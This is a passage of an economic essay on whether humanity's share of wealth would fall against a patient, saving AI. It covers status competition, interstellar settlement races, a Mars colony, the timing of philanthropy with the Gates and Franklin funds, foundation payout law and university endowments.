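People who accumulate wealth for status want to be richer than somebody else, so their saving depends on whom they compare themselves with. Some evidence suggests that people compare themselves with AI. HIIG's *Emotionless competition at work* (2025), an article from a Berlin research institute, describes an experiment in which 797 people imagined having just finished a poker tournament. Those who read that they had done worse than an AI opponent trusted the AI less as a partner on an unrelated task. The loss was imaginary and did not involve economic rank. The article also notes that people often protect their self-esteem by withdrawing from whoever has beaten them. If status seekers reacted to richer AI owners in that way, they might stop trying to outdo them.

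In Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite's *Incorporating Concern for Relative Wealth into Economic Models* (1995), people want to be richer than others only because rank gets them things that no market sells, such as a marriage partner. In the marriage example, each woman chooses how hard to work, each man has a fixed endowment, and couples share everything. The most productive woman therefore marries the richest man, the second most productive marries the second richest, and so on. Producing a little more lets a woman marry a richer man, which gives her a reason to work harder than she otherwise would. In their worked example, this competition multiplies each woman's effort by 1 + g, where g measures how much an extra unit of output improves her match, so effort doubles when g is 1.

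Cole and colleagues show that if a population splits into societies whose members marry only each other, people compete for status only within their own society. AI systems with no interest in human spouses, invitations or admiration would be a separate society. People would then keep accumulating wealth to compete with one another for status, however rich the AI systems became. But they would only be trying to keep up with other people, so everyone could consume the same fraction of their wealth and hold their place in the human ranking while AI overtook them all.

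Even if AI systems did compete for the same prizes, they might not motivate people for long. In the model, each woman works harder to avoid falling behind those just beneath her, so removing the top half of the women, together with the men they would have married, does not change what the rest do. By the same logic, AI owners would motivate a rich human most while they were slightly poorer and catching up, and would stop mattering to that person once they were well ahead. Wide gaps in wealth also weaken the motive, because getting a little richer then moves a person past hardly anyone. If full automation spreads fortunes as far apart as Trammell and Patel expect, competition among the richest humans could weaken too.

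This stretches a model of work in a single period to cover centuries of saving. In an earlier paper, *Social Norms, Savings Behavior, and Growth* (1992), Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite found that people with identical tastes can settle into different patterns of status and saving. So a society might stop awarding rank for wealth, and the motive would then disappear. *Relative Wealth, Status Seeking, and Catching Up* finds, more hopefully, that a concern for relative wealth can lead the poor to catch up with the rich eventually. This result requires, among other things, a suitable curve in the production function, which describes how output responds to more capital. It is unclear whether that condition would hold in an economy where extra capital stayed useful without limit.

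Status seekers can also compete by spending. Trammell places their choices on a spectrum, from useless monuments and large entourages, through productive assets that impress others, to competing to own the most. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, agrees that the desire to outdo others is hard to satiate, but expects people to pursue it through exclusive things that humans make or do. When people bid for art prints in one of his experiments, exclusivity added 44% to the value of a human artist's print, but only 21% to that of an AI-generated one.

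If Imas is right, rich people will spend on status instead of accumulating, but humanity's share of wealth may fall by less than the amount they spend. A billionaire who hires a dancer for a private performance uses up an evening of her labour, which would produce little else in a fully automated economy. Like a gift between people, the fee reduces human wealth only when someone spends it on things that use up productive resources.

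## Settling space

People who want to fill other star systems with good lives need to reach those systems before someone else claims them. While doing so, they behave much like someone who only wants to own as many stars as possible. Using resources and acquiring them are more alike in settling space than in any of the other expansive ends, at least if the settlers can wait.

Most writers on space settlement assume that machines would go first. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that lands near a star, builds copies of itself from the material there and launches them towards other stars. Armstrong and Sandberg, in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that launching probes towards the entire reachable universe would be relatively simple for a civilisation that already spanned many stars.

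### Expanding first and enjoying later

In 2012 Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-run future, imagined two civilisations spreading from neighbouring regions at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would do almost exactly as well as the Locusts, because they could spread just as fast and wait until they had reached the most distant galaxies before creating those happy lives.

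Any probe needs a capable AI, star maps and designs for everything it will have to build, which might fill many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The only extra load is the instructions to start creating good lives later, which might add one part in a billion to that data. Data storage would be a small part of the probe's mass, next to the engines, fuel and shielding, so Shulman guessed that the instructions might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind.

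In a universe with endless unclaimed stars, even this would be ruinous, because the faster civilisation would eventually surround the slower one and take nearly everything. But the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so the race has an end. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) works out what these limits mean for spacefaring civilisations. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) estimates that something travelling at the speed of light could reach at most about 4.7 billion parsecs, or 15 billion light years.

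If both civilisations aim at the same star and nothing else differs, the one that lags by four days still loses it. Shulman's conclusion therefore depends partly on luck, since he expects meteorite impacts and the uneven spacing of stars to matter far more than the lag. The civilisations' different starting places also help, because each can reach one side of the universe first.

Nearly everything the Eudaimonians spend on expansion comes back as resources that serve their aims, so the retained share is close to 1 or above it. A human population with this goal would be as hard for a patient AI to outgrow as Carlsmith's utilitarian was for the AI that wanted paperclips.

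### Whether the settlers would really wait

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Shulman that this strategy takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Settlers have to compete as hard as everyone else, and can relax only in places that have fallen too far behind the frontier to affect the competition. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. This seems right if engineers can set a probe's goals reliably, although the people who pay for the probe still have to choose those goals.

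Hanson (1998) had described a much bleaker race 14 years earlier in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. In his model, "seeds" land at "oases" such as stars, grow colonies there and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights in an unclaimed star, so whoever arrives first gets it. Colonists' values vary, and after enough generations only those whose values make them travel as fast as possible remain at the front.

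At the front, on average, only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another colony. If more survived, some colonists could pull ahead by trading the surplus for an earlier departure or a longer flight. Colonists who fall behind rush to catch up instead of building anything that lasts. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

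Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, is less bleak about the regions behind the front. Colonists can remain competitive for a long time even if they occasionally divert a tiny fraction of their resources to people who stay put. Those people could then develop their star and resettle the deserted stars nearby. Who ends up with a region depends on who passed through it first and how often they left someone behind. A group that wants good lives would need a large presence at the front, but could keep much of what it settled. Hanson did not present this as a confident forecast. He put at least a 5% chance on his assumptions applying well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

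Much of the disagreement depends on how often probes have to stop. Hanson assumes that no probe can reliably and rapidly cross a million light years in one voyage. If probes stopped every 10 light years on a journey of 10 billion, natural selection would have a billion generations in which to favour speed over everything else. Sandberg considers probes that can cross between galaxies, and suggests that stops about 100 million parsecs apart might be reasonable, which would mean about 30 generations over the same distance. He also finds that the resources used for speed would be very small compared with what the probes could reach, so the race Hanson describes would use up little of what is available.

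Fewer generations also leave fewer chances for goals to mutate. A commenter on Shulman's argument worried that a probe whose goals had changed in favour of speed would outrun the others. Shulman thought this unlikely, because computers can compare redundant copies of their instructions and correct the errors, which living things mostly cannot do. But error correction protects only the text of the instructions. It would preserve a mistake present at launch, and a machine that keeps learning for billions of years might come to interpret the same text differently.

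The same commenter asked whether settlers would have to devote all their resources to defence. Hanson expects defence to take few resources, because an attacker must bring its forces across interstellar space while even a moderately developed colony can use the resources of a whole star. Sandberg assumes that owners could threaten to destroy what they hold, so that an invader would gain nothing. But neither obstacle would deter an attacker who was happy to see the resources destroyed, and Hanson accepts that such an attacker might have the means to build long-range weapons to destroy them.

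Settlers who felt threatened could use up their resources quickly, as Shulman pointed out. This could be extremely wasteful, because a given amount of energy will support more computation once the universe is colder. Sandberg cites an estimate that using resources too early could reduce the total computation by a factor of 10³⁰. The settlers would still have had good lives, but far fewer than if they had waited.

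### What it costs to enjoy some of it early

People alive now will not wait until the last galaxy is settled to start consuming. Suppose they want to build up a certain amount of wealth before launching their probes, and consume a fraction f of their returns along the way. Their wealth grows at (1 − f) times the rate it otherwise would, so the build-up takes 1/(1 − f) times as long. If they consume 1% of their returns, a build-up that would otherwise take 100 years takes about 101, whatever the rate of return.

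Ord (2020) calculates in *The precipice* that each year of delay shrinks the part of the universe we could reach by only about one part in five billion. The extra year may lose us more if a rival consumes nothing and is ready on time. The table compares the two losses, using an illustrative return of 5%.

| Share of returns consumed | Years to reach the same wealth | Reachable universe lost by waiting | Wealth after 100 years, compared with a rival that consumes nothing |
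|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 101 | 1 part in 5 billion | 5% less |
| 10% | 111 | 1 part in 450 million | 39% less |
| 50% | 200 | 1 part in 50 million | 92% less |

Even the 5% in the first row could be decisive. Sandberg considers two groups that start from the same place at the same time, each knowing the other's plans. The richer group can send an equally heavy probe to every target the poorer one chooses and use its extra resources to make each probe faster, so it reaches every target first. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, humans with 49% of the resources could expect about 49% of the influence, but in this race they would get nothing.

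In the first section's example, humans fall below half of all wealth after about 230 years, so the launch date could decide whether they took nearly everything or almost nothing. Waiting also has advantages, because a later, faster ship can overtake an earlier one. According to Sandberg, on a journey of a billion light years it is worth waiting a year to gain about a billionth of the speed of light. He concludes that rational competitors might all wait until their technology stops improving. Such a wait would favor a patient AI, because humans who consumed more than it did would lose some of their share of wealth to it before any ship launched.

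This result is less harsh once both groups can reach the maximum speed for a probe. Dust and radiation would break up anything faster, so at that limit extra money buys more probes but not more speed. Sandberg compares launching probes to buying lottery tickets, so a smaller group would have a chance. It might also win by expanding nearby first, if the stronger group doesn't do the same. In one of his examples, the stronger group heads straight for a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. The weaker group would take 361 years by the direct route, but it can arrive after 214 if it first gathers resources from nearby stars.

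Before anyone leaves, humans and AI systems could also agree on how to divide the stars. Sandberg warns that nobody can enforce coordination over such distances later, so starting without good rules could lead to enormous waste.

### Sending people instead of probes

Shulman's figure of one part in a trillion covers carrying instructions, and bodies are much heavier. Sandberg lists proposed payloads for self-copying probes ranging from 500 tonnes to less than a microgram, including one of 30 grams. An adult weighs more than 2,000 times as much as the 30-gram payload, not counting air, food or shielding. Even a ship with a perfect engine must start its journey with 3.7 times the mass of its payload to be able to brake from 87% of the speed of light. Living passengers would also consume resources throughout the voyage, while a probe could spend most of it on standby.

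Hanson imagines settling space with a seed somewhere between a grain of pollen and a battleship, rather than with crewed ships. He thinks our descendants might travel inside it or arrive later as signals. People who insisted on travelling in their own bodies could let the probes claim the stars and follow more slowly, but they could not reach everywhere the probes could. By Sandberg's figures, travellers who kept to half the speed of light could get about half as far as light, which gives them only about an eighth of the volume light could reach.

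The people who stayed behind would lose touch with much of what they had paid for. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* — 

a paper from 2022 — shows how much. Call the greatest distance that light could still cover R. A civilisation that expands at a fraction v of the speed of light will eventually reach a distance of vR. For a colony to send a signal home, however, the outward journey and the returning signal must both fit within the limit, so the colony can be no farther away than vR/(1 + v). The fraction of the final volume that can ever signal home is therefore

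1/(1 + v)³

If settlers travel at about 26% of the speed of light, half of their colonies could ever send a message home. That share falls to about 30% at half the speed of light, and to an eighth close to the speed of light. The rest could never send home a message or a dividend.

Bringing the matter itself home would also use up much of it. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) considers ways for a civilisation to gather distant mass before the expansion of the universe carries it off. One method would keep 35% of the mass within reach, while another, which beams the mass home as energy, would keep only 7.7%.

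The retained share of a colony beyond signalling range is therefore zero if we count only the founders' own wealth. If we count humanity's wealth, the share depends on whether the colonists are human, or at least act for humans. Founders who only want good lives to exist somewhere may count the whole colony as a success even though they will never hear from it.

### A city on Mars

Mars is close enough for messages, cargo and living settlers, and settling it already has a rich backer. At a conference in September 2016, Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, said "I really don't have any other motivation for personally accumulating assets" except to contribute as much as he could to making life multi-planetary (TriplePundit, *Elon Musk Outlines His Plan to Colonize Mars*, 2016). He later repeated on Twitter that he was "accumulating resources to help make life multiplanetary",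 according to Tesmanian, a fan site. His reason, given in *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species*, is that some disaster will eventually wipe out humanity if it stays on Earth.

SpaceX has since tied its founder's pay to the goal. In January 2026 its board granted Musk a billion restricted shares in 15 equal parts. According to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026), he must raise the company's market value to $7.5 trillion and establish a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars to receive them all. Fortune (2026) valued the award at $600 billion or more. His existing stake was worth about $700 billion at the valuation SpaceX then expected.

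The award cannot pay for founding the city, because Musk receives the shares only after a million people live there. He might want them to expand the city, or for the control they bring, since each carries ten votes. The terms also don't require the city to earn anything. The company could reach $7.5 trillion by selling internet access and AI on Earth while the city ran at a loss.

So far, the goal of settling space has mostly led to ordinary investment. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists "cities on other planets" among the company's ultimate aims, but describes a business that has launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023 and has about 10.3 million internet subscribers. Rockets that could one day carry settlers can already launch satellites, so money spent on them may keep its value even if nobody moves to Mars. The share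 of spending that keeps its value is likely to fall later, when the money goes into greenhouses and air supplies that are useful only on Mars.

Musk's target fare is about $200,000 a person, roughly the price of an average American home in 2016, according to The Verge Today. A million tickets at that price would come to $200 billion, less than a third of the reported value of his stake. But the fare is a target, not an estimate of the journey's cost, and it leaves out most of what a city needs. A settler's ticket would probably count as household consumption in the national accounts, although Schultz treated the cost of moving to better work as investment in people.

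We can only guess how much such a city would retain for its backers, but an example with invented figures shows what matters most. Suppose each dollar spent on it leaves only 10 cents' worth of productive assets after 30 years, because the city still imports nearly everything. The city then grows 8% a year, while investments elsewhere earn 5%. Humans own the whole city, but the original funders' stake shrinks from 90% after 30 years to 40% after a century and 5% after two centuries, as settlers build their own firms and perhaps declare independence.

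| Years after the outlay | Value of $1 invested elsewhere | Value of $1 spent on the city | θ for humanity | θ for the funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $4.48 | $0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 100 | $148 | $27 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 200 | $22,000 | $80,600 | 3.7 | 0.18 |

For the first century the city is close to pure consumption, whether we count the returns to humanity as a whole or only those to the funders. For humanity, it overtakes ordinary investment after about 157 years, but even after 200 years the funders hold less than a fifth of what they would have had by investing elsewhere. Most of their outlay would in effect be a gift to the settlers' descendants. *Can Deep Altruism Sustain Space Settlement?* (2018) discusses whether people could finance a settlement for the benefit of future generations.

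The good result for humanity depends almost entirely on the city's extra three percentage points of growth. If the city grew at 5%, like everything else, θ would stay at 0.02. New land and minerals might let it grow faster for a while, but a million people who need air and radiation shielding would be competing with AI-owned factories on the same planet that need neither. If full automation raised returns elsewhere to 30%, the city's θ after 30 years would be about one hundred-thousandth.

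In the cases Hanson could solve in his model of starships, colonists whose main aim was to stay at the frontier would likewise not launch until growth at home had slowed. People who want to settle Mars and also keep humanity's share of wealth might do better to invest on Earth first, as Musk says he is doing, and build the city when returns are lower. But by then they or their heirs may have lost interest.

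Musk would probably reject this way of judging the city, because he wants it as insurance. If a disaster killed everyone on Earth, a self-sufficient city on Mars would hold everything that humans still owned, however poor an investment it had been. This is a good reason to build one early if the disaster is an asteroid, but a weaker one if it is hostile AI, which could travel to Mars more easily than people can.

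### A probe that owns itself

A further difficulty, which Trammell raised on Patel's podcast, is that gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's output, counts only final consumption and investment goods. Patel asked how a von Neumann probe would show up in it. Trammell imagined that the law recognised the probe as a person that owned itself. It would then have to choose between spending a little more on a baby probe, which would colonise another star system, and spending it on something like a ballerina, which it might not value very much. Imas thought the answer to Patel's question would depend completely on how we did the accounting for AI beings.

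If a human-owned company owned a probe that built another probe, statisticians would count the new probe as a machine and record it as capital formation, and human wealth would rise. If the first probe were instead a corporation that no human owned, they could record the same investment, but the human share of wealth would fall.

Treating the probe as the accounts now treat a person would produce the oddest figures. Parents' spending on a child counts as household consumption, and the child does not appear on anyone's balance sheet. Likewise, a probe that spent all its income on building another probe would seem to consume everything and save nothing. The consumption gap would then make humans look like the patient savers, even while probes were taking over one star system after another.

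Statisticians could also leave the probes out, since no one buys or sells anything when a probe builds more probes from an asteroid. GDP would then consist mainly of what humans still bought, including one another's services. Patel asked whether labour's share of income could be high if such probes were possible, and Trammell thought it could, "the way we usually count it".

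## Large-scale philanthropy

Someone giving away a fortune has to choose when to give it. They can spend it all by a fixed date, keep the capital permanently and give away what it earns, or let it grow for a long time before giving much. The timing affects how much of the money is consumed, how much goes to recipients who might save it, and how much stays under the donor's direction.

### Spending everything by a deadline

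In 2025, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wrote in *My new deadline* that he will give virtually all his wealth to the Gates Foundation, which will close permanently on 31 December 2045. Its original charter had allowed it to continue until several decades after the founders' deaths. AP (2025) reported that the foundation had an endowment of $77 billion and that Gates's promised gift was worth about $107 billion. The foundation gave away more than $100 billion in its first 25 years, and Gates expects it to spend more than $200 billion in the next 20.

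A foundation with a closing date can give more each year than one meant to last forever. Briefly's *Bill Gates says he's closing his foundation in 2045* quotes Gates as saying that a "forever foundation" would have to spend about $6 billion a year instead of $9 billion. The ratio is similar for a fund that earns 5% a year, which can pay out 5% of its initial value every year forever, or 8% a year for 20 years before running out.

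Nearly all this money will leave Gates's control, as he intends, so its retained share on his own account is close to zero. Much of it pays for things that people use up, such as vaccine doses and nurses' time. Research leaves more behind, because a new vaccine or a hardier seed will still be useful after the foundation has closed, although the foundation won't control who uses it. Gates also finances TerraPower, a nuclear energy company, and Breakthrough Energy, which invests in companies that try to produce more energy with lower emissions. He will put any profits from them into the foundation, which must also give those away by 2045.

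For humanity as a whole, the lives that philanthropy saves also matter. Gates credits Gavi and the Global Fund, two health organisations his foundation helped to create, with saving more than 80 million lives. Schultz would have counted much of this spending as investment in people, though full automation would reduce how much it raises their earnings.

### Keeping the capital for ever

A foundation that spends only its returns never runs out of money. With $100 billion and a 5% annual return, it can give away $5 billion a year and still have $100 billion a century later. The recipients spend or save each year's $5 billion, while the trustees continue to control the capital.

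But the fund stays the same size while other fortunes grow. By the first section's formula, if a foundation spends 5% of its wealth a year, the ratio of its wealth to a patient AI's halves about every 14 years. If the two started with equal wealth, the foundation would have less than 1% of the AI's wealth after a century. It could still pay for the same number of vaccines, but it would have little chance of outbidding the AI for anything in fixed supply.

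### Waiting 200 years

Benjamin Franklin left money to grow for two centuries. According to *Divvying Up Ben* (DeLeon, 1993), he got the idea from a French mathematician who made fun of American optimism by writing about a man who left a small sum in his will to collect interest for 500 years. Franklin wrote back to thank him.

*Franklin's Will* left £1,000 (about $4,444) each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities would lend the money at 5% to married tradesmen under 25 who had finished an apprenticeship. Borrowers would repay a tenth of the principal each year, and the managers would lend it out again. Franklin expected each fund to reach £131,000 after 100 years, when the city would spend £100,000 on public works such as bridges and baths. He expected the remaining £31,000 to grow to £4,061,000 by the end of the second century. The city and its state would then divide that sum and decide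 how to use it, as Franklin did not presume "to carry my views farther".

Benjamin Franklin's funds for Philadelphia and Boston grew more slowly than he had hoped. He forecast about $18 million for each city. According to Billy Penn (2023), Philadelphia had about $2.25 million in 1990 and Boston had about $4.5 million. If each fund paid out three-quarters of its money after exactly 100 years, these sums imply average annual returns of about 3.9% and 4.2%. Earning roughly one percentage point less than planned left Philadelphia with an eighth of the forecast and Boston with a quarter.

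Franklin's plan would have used up very little in the first century. Borrowers would have repaid their loans with interest and kept whatever else their workshops earned. But Yenawine (1995) found in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* that the managers in both cities failed to keep lending to individuals in the way Franklin had asked. Boston put most of its money into what Yenawine, speaking to DeLeon, called "a savings company for the rich". Philadelphia kept lending to individuals, though mostly for home mortgages in the last 50 years. Yenawine thought this was closer to what Franklin wanted, but it left Philadelphia with half as much money as Boston.

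Some of the money went to purposes Franklin could not have foreseen. The first payout helped create a science museum in Philadelphia, which received another $850,000 after the second century, according to The Franklin Institute's *Benjamin Franklin's Donor Story*. In 1990 the city's mayor proposed a party with the entertainers Ben Vereen and Aretha Franklin. A judge instead preserved part of Franklin's purpose by assigning most of the Philadelphia money to helping the city's high school graduates go into trades, crafts and applied sciences.

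The table shows what would happen to a fund of 100 that earned a steady 5%, with no mismanagement.

| Plan | Paid out in the first 20 years | Paid out in the first 100 years | Left in the fund after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend it over 20 years | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| Keep the capital for ever | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| Give nothing for a century | 0 | 0 | 13,150 |

All three plans are worth 100 today at a 5% discount rate, so an investor would have no reason to prefer one. A donor's reason to prefer one therefore has to come from how much good the money can do at different times.

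### Trammell's case for patience

*How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020) presents Trammell's argument that donors should consider investing now and letting later generations decide how to spend the money, because those generations would have more of it and know more about how to use it. Trammell accepts that the investments could fail or that society's values could change, but thinks the potential benefits outweigh those risks.

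A growing fund isn't enough to justify waiting, because the people a donor could help may also be getting richer. Suppose the fund earns 5% a year, poor people's incomes grow by 2% a year, and a dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich. After 50 years, each dollar has grown to about $11.50, and each of those dollars does about 37% as much good as a dollar does now, so the donor achieves about 4.3 times as much by waiting. A patient donor, who cares as much about people in 50 years as about people today, would count that whole gain, while an impatient donor who gives benefits 3% less weight for each year of delay would see no advantage in waiting.

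Trammell (2020) points out in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* that other donors also affect the choice. His *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021) develops this point by studying donors who support the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest cases, the more patient donors spend nothing early on and the less patient ones spend nothing later.

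In a simple example, two donors have $100 million each, and money doubles between now and later. The patient donor values good done now and later equally, while the impatient donor gives later good a quarter of the weight. If each doubling of total spending in a period does the same amount of extra good, the patient donor wants half of their combined fortune spent now, and the impatient donor wants four-fifths. The impatient donor therefore spends all $100 million now. That is already the half the patient donor wants spent now, so the patient donor waits and spends $200 million later.

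Alone, the impatient donor would have saved $20 million for later. They can spend it now because they know the patient donor will pay for the later work. Trammell calls this a first-mover advantage. While it lasts, the patient donor spends as little as a patient AI does, so their wealth grows as fast as the AI's if both earn the same returns, but the impatient donor soon runs out of money.

### A cause with no upper limit

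Many charitable goals can be finished. Bill Gates wants no mother or child to die of a preventable cause, and he is optimistic that the world can eradicate malaria and measles by 2045. Once malaria is eradicated, more money can't further that goal. A donor with only goals like these could eventually have enough money, even if that took more than any individual has today.

A total utilitarian judges the world by adding up everyone's welfare, so each additional happy life counts equally no matter how many people already exist. Trammell told Patel that this could make someone's desire for future wealth "almost unsatiating". He traced the idea at least as far back as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Astronomical Waste*. In Trammell's version, people would build Dyson spheres, structures that surround stars and capture their energy, to power simulations of happy minds.

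If every star can support the same number of happy lives, a total utilitarian values the billionth star as much as the first, so any return that more than covers the risk of loss is a reason to keep investing. The utilitarian eventually uses up the energy by running those lives, but has good reason to do this last, like Shulman's Eudaimonians.

Whether large-scale giving is an expansive end depends on what the donor thinks is good. Many people want to make people happy but don't see value in creating more happy people. A donor with this view would run out of uses for money once everyone was doing well.

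### Why some donors give now

Gates says there are "too many urgent problems to solve" for him to hold on to money that could help people. He also told Fortune that spending it sooner "allows us to be very ambitious".

A donor who waits will do less good if the cost of doing good rises faster than the fund grows. According to Gates, 12 million children under five died in 1990 and 5 million in 2019. Donors and governments may have started with the deaths that were cheapest to prevent, leaving those that cost more. If the cost of saving a life rose by 7% a year while a fund earned 5%, waiting 20 years would cut the number of lives the fund could save by nearly a third.

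The benefits of some grants also build up over time. If a foundation helps to eradicate malaria 20 years early, it spares people 20 years of the disease. People who survive as a result can work, raise children and help others, but none of this appears in the foundation's accounts. Some losses from waiting also can't be made up later, such as the deaths of children whom an earlier grant would have saved.

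Total utilitarians have their own reason to hurry, since humanity might not survive to use the stars. By Ord's figure in the previous section, each year of delay loses about one part in five billion of the universe we could reach, so raising humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point is worth at least as much as starting to settle space 50 million years sooner. A utilitarian who found a grant that could improve our chances that much should probably make it now, even if it used up their whole fortune. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* questions whether its argument covers such grants, because there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing these risks changes over time. So even someone who could always use more wealth might not accumulate any.

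Full automation would strengthen both the case for giving later and the case for giving now. At a return of 30% a year, money grows 190-fold in 20 years, so a donor who expected such returns before 2045 would have a strong reason to hold some back. But a world growing that fast might have little malaria or poverty left to spend it on. Grants that affect how people develop and govern AI might also do the most good before the returns arrive.

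The retained share can't determine when to give, because it measures how much influence a donor keeps, not how much good they do. A grant that saves a thousand children may be the best use of the money even if it leaves the donor with nothing. A fund that grows unspent for a century keeps its influence but helps few people in that time. If patient AI later comes to own nearly everything, the grant will still have saved those children, though people may have little say over what happens to their descendants.

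### What American law counts as giving

American private foundations can't postpone all their spending indefinitely, because the U.S. Code's *Taxes on failure to distribute income* requires them to pay out about 5% of the market value of their assets each year. The 5% applies to assets that a foundation doesn't use directly for its charitable work, minus any debt it took on to buy them. The foundation has until the end of the following year to make the payments, and then owes a 30% tax on any shortfall.

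Payments that meet the requirement are called qualifying distributions. The statute, Treasury regulations and Internal Revenue Service guidance set the rules for them. Some qualifying distributions use up resources, while others look more like investment.

| What the foundation pays for | Does it count towards the 5%? | What happens to the resources |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines for a poor country | Yes | People use them up |
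| Reasonable salaries for the staff who run its grants | Yes | The foundation uses up their labour |
| An interest-free loan to a needy student | Yes | The money comes back to the foundation |
| A building for its own charitable work | Yes | The foundation keeps the building |
| A gift to an independent hospital's investment fund | Yes | The hospital keeps the money invested |
| Shares to pay for later grants | No | The foundation keeps the shares |
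| A gift to a charity that it controls | Only if the charity pays out the same amount by the end of the next year | It depends on what the charity does |

A foundation can count administrative costs without a fixed limit, as long as they are reasonable and necessary for its charitable purposes, according to the IRS's *Administrative expenses treated as qualifying distributions*. The IRS's *IRC Section 4942(g)(2), Certain Set-Asides* explains that a foundation can also count money it has not yet paid out if it reserves the money, usually for up to five years, for a specific project that would benefit from the delay.

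The student loan is a programme-related investment. The IRS defines this as an investment whose main purpose is charitable and for which making money is not a significant purpose. Foundations can also buy shares in businesses this way, and a potentially high return does not automatically disqualify the investment. Because the legal classification depends on the foundation's purpose and the retained share, θ, depends on how much money comes back, an investment that did unexpectedly well could have a θ above 1 and still count as giving.

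These investments help a foundation meet the rule in two ways: they count towards the payout, and they are excluded from the assets on which the foundation owes 5%, as the Federal Register's *Examples of Program-Related Investments* (2012) explains. For an interest-free loan of $1 million repaid after ten years, θ is about 0.61 at a return of 5%, but the full $1 million counts as paid out. When the borrower repays the loan, the foundation must add $1 million to that year's required payout, but it can cover this addition by lending the money again.

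Franklin's loans to young tradesmen resemble one of the IRS's examples, low-interest loans to small businesses whose disadvantaged owners can't easily borrow elsewhere. A modern foundation might therefore be able to follow part of his plan and still meet the payout rule.

The hospital example in the table comes from the U.S. Treasury's *Qualifying distributions defined*. A foundation that cares for old people gives cash to an independent hospital, which must keep the money invested in a fund named after the foundation's creator and spend the income on care for the aged. The entire gift counts as paid out, although the hospital has not yet spent any of it and the foundation has decided what the income will pay for. For humanity as a whole, this is saving, and much of it still serves the donor's aims.

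Lawmakers included the condition on passing gifts along to stop foundations from handing their income to one another without using it for charity, as the IRS explains. Even so, the rule is better at making foundations give money away than at making anyone spend it.

The payout requirement restrains a foundation less when returns are higher. A foundation that pays out 5% a year stays the same size if it earns 5%, but if it earns 30%, it grows by 25% a year and doubles in about three years. Trammell and Patel think the minimum will be "close to meaningless" at the returns they expect after full automation, unless lawmakers raise it. They add that foundations can already avoid much of the requirement.

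Such a foundation's wealth would easily outgrow that of people who spend most of their income, but it would fall behind as fast as before against a patient AI that earned the same return and spent nothing.

### A spending minimum for everyone

The spending minimum that Trammell and Patel suggest for individuals could apply each year, or over a lifetime through a limit on how much people may leave to their heirs. If the government confiscated whatever people failed to spend, the rule would work like a 100% tax on saving above a certain level. Trammell and Patel call this "somewhat ham-fisted", but see an advantage in its being simple and in politicians not having to call it a tax.

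The effect on humanity's share would depend on whether the rule also covered AI owners. In the first section's example, people spend 2% of their wealth a year, and AI reaches half of all wealth after about 230 years. A 5% minimum that applied only to people would shorten this to about 92 years if they used up everything they spent. If AI systems also had to use up 5%, both groups would consume at the same rate and the human share would stop falling.

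Trammell and Patel noted a loophole: owners could meet the rule by "spending" on things closer to investment. This would weaken the rule most against the owners who most need restraining. A patient AI that wanted to build more factories could meet its minimum by paying for research into better factories, and keep nearly all of the benefit. Most people would spend at least some of their minimum on food and travel. The consumption gap would remain even though everyone reported spending the same 5%.

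To prevent this, lawmakers could count only spending that leaves little under the spender's control. Research would qualify only if the spender published the results for anyone to use. The existing ban on counting most gifts to controlled charities works similarly. Enforcing such a rule for research would be harder, because a large owner may gain more than anyone else from published results.

Trammell and Patel also mention a maximum spending rate, which would stop poorer people from using up the assets that they and their heirs will live on. They propose it to limit inequality between people, but it would also slow the loss of wealth to AI. If people could use up no more than 1% of their wealth a year, AI would take about 460 years to reach half of all wealth, instead of 230. The limit would be hardest on people who depend on small fortunes, since 1% of very little may not be enough to live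 on.

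## Building lasting institutions

Universities, museums and churches can outlive the families and companies around them, partly because they own wealth that they don't intend to spend. A university's endowment is a pool of investments that helps pay for its work each year. Harvard's is worth about $53 billion (Tait, *Revisiting Henry Hansmann*, 2025). But a fund can last for centuries while its share of the world's wealth falls almost to nothing, so founders may need much less wealth to make an institution last than to keep it powerful.

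### Tobin's rule

The economist James Tobin's *What Is Permanent Endowment Income?* (1974) describes how university trustees decide what to spend. They assume the university is immortal and look for the amount it can spend every year forever. Tobin called them "guardians of the future against the claims of the present". An endowment that pays for 50 professors today should still pay for 50 in 2200. Trustees may add activities when a new gift arrives, but they shouldn't spend more now in expectation of later gifts.

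Henry Hansmann, a Yale law professor, notes in *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?* (1990) that Tobin was interpreting the trustees' views and did not clearly endorse them. Yale followed a version of the rule. It estimated its long-run return at 4.5% after inflation, so it aimed to spend 4.5% of the endowment a year. To avoid sudden cuts, it set each year's spending at 70% of the previous year's plus 30% of what the 4.5% rule would give. If a $2 billion fund that had been spending $90 million fell to $1.6 billion, the next year's spending would fall to $84.6 million instead of $72 million.

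American colleges still do much the same. The *2025 NACUBO-Commonfund Study of Endowments* covers 657 institutions with combined endowments of $944 billion. They spent 4.9% of their endowments on average, and many aim to earn about 5% above inflation, which would replace what they spend.

### Constant value and a shrinking share

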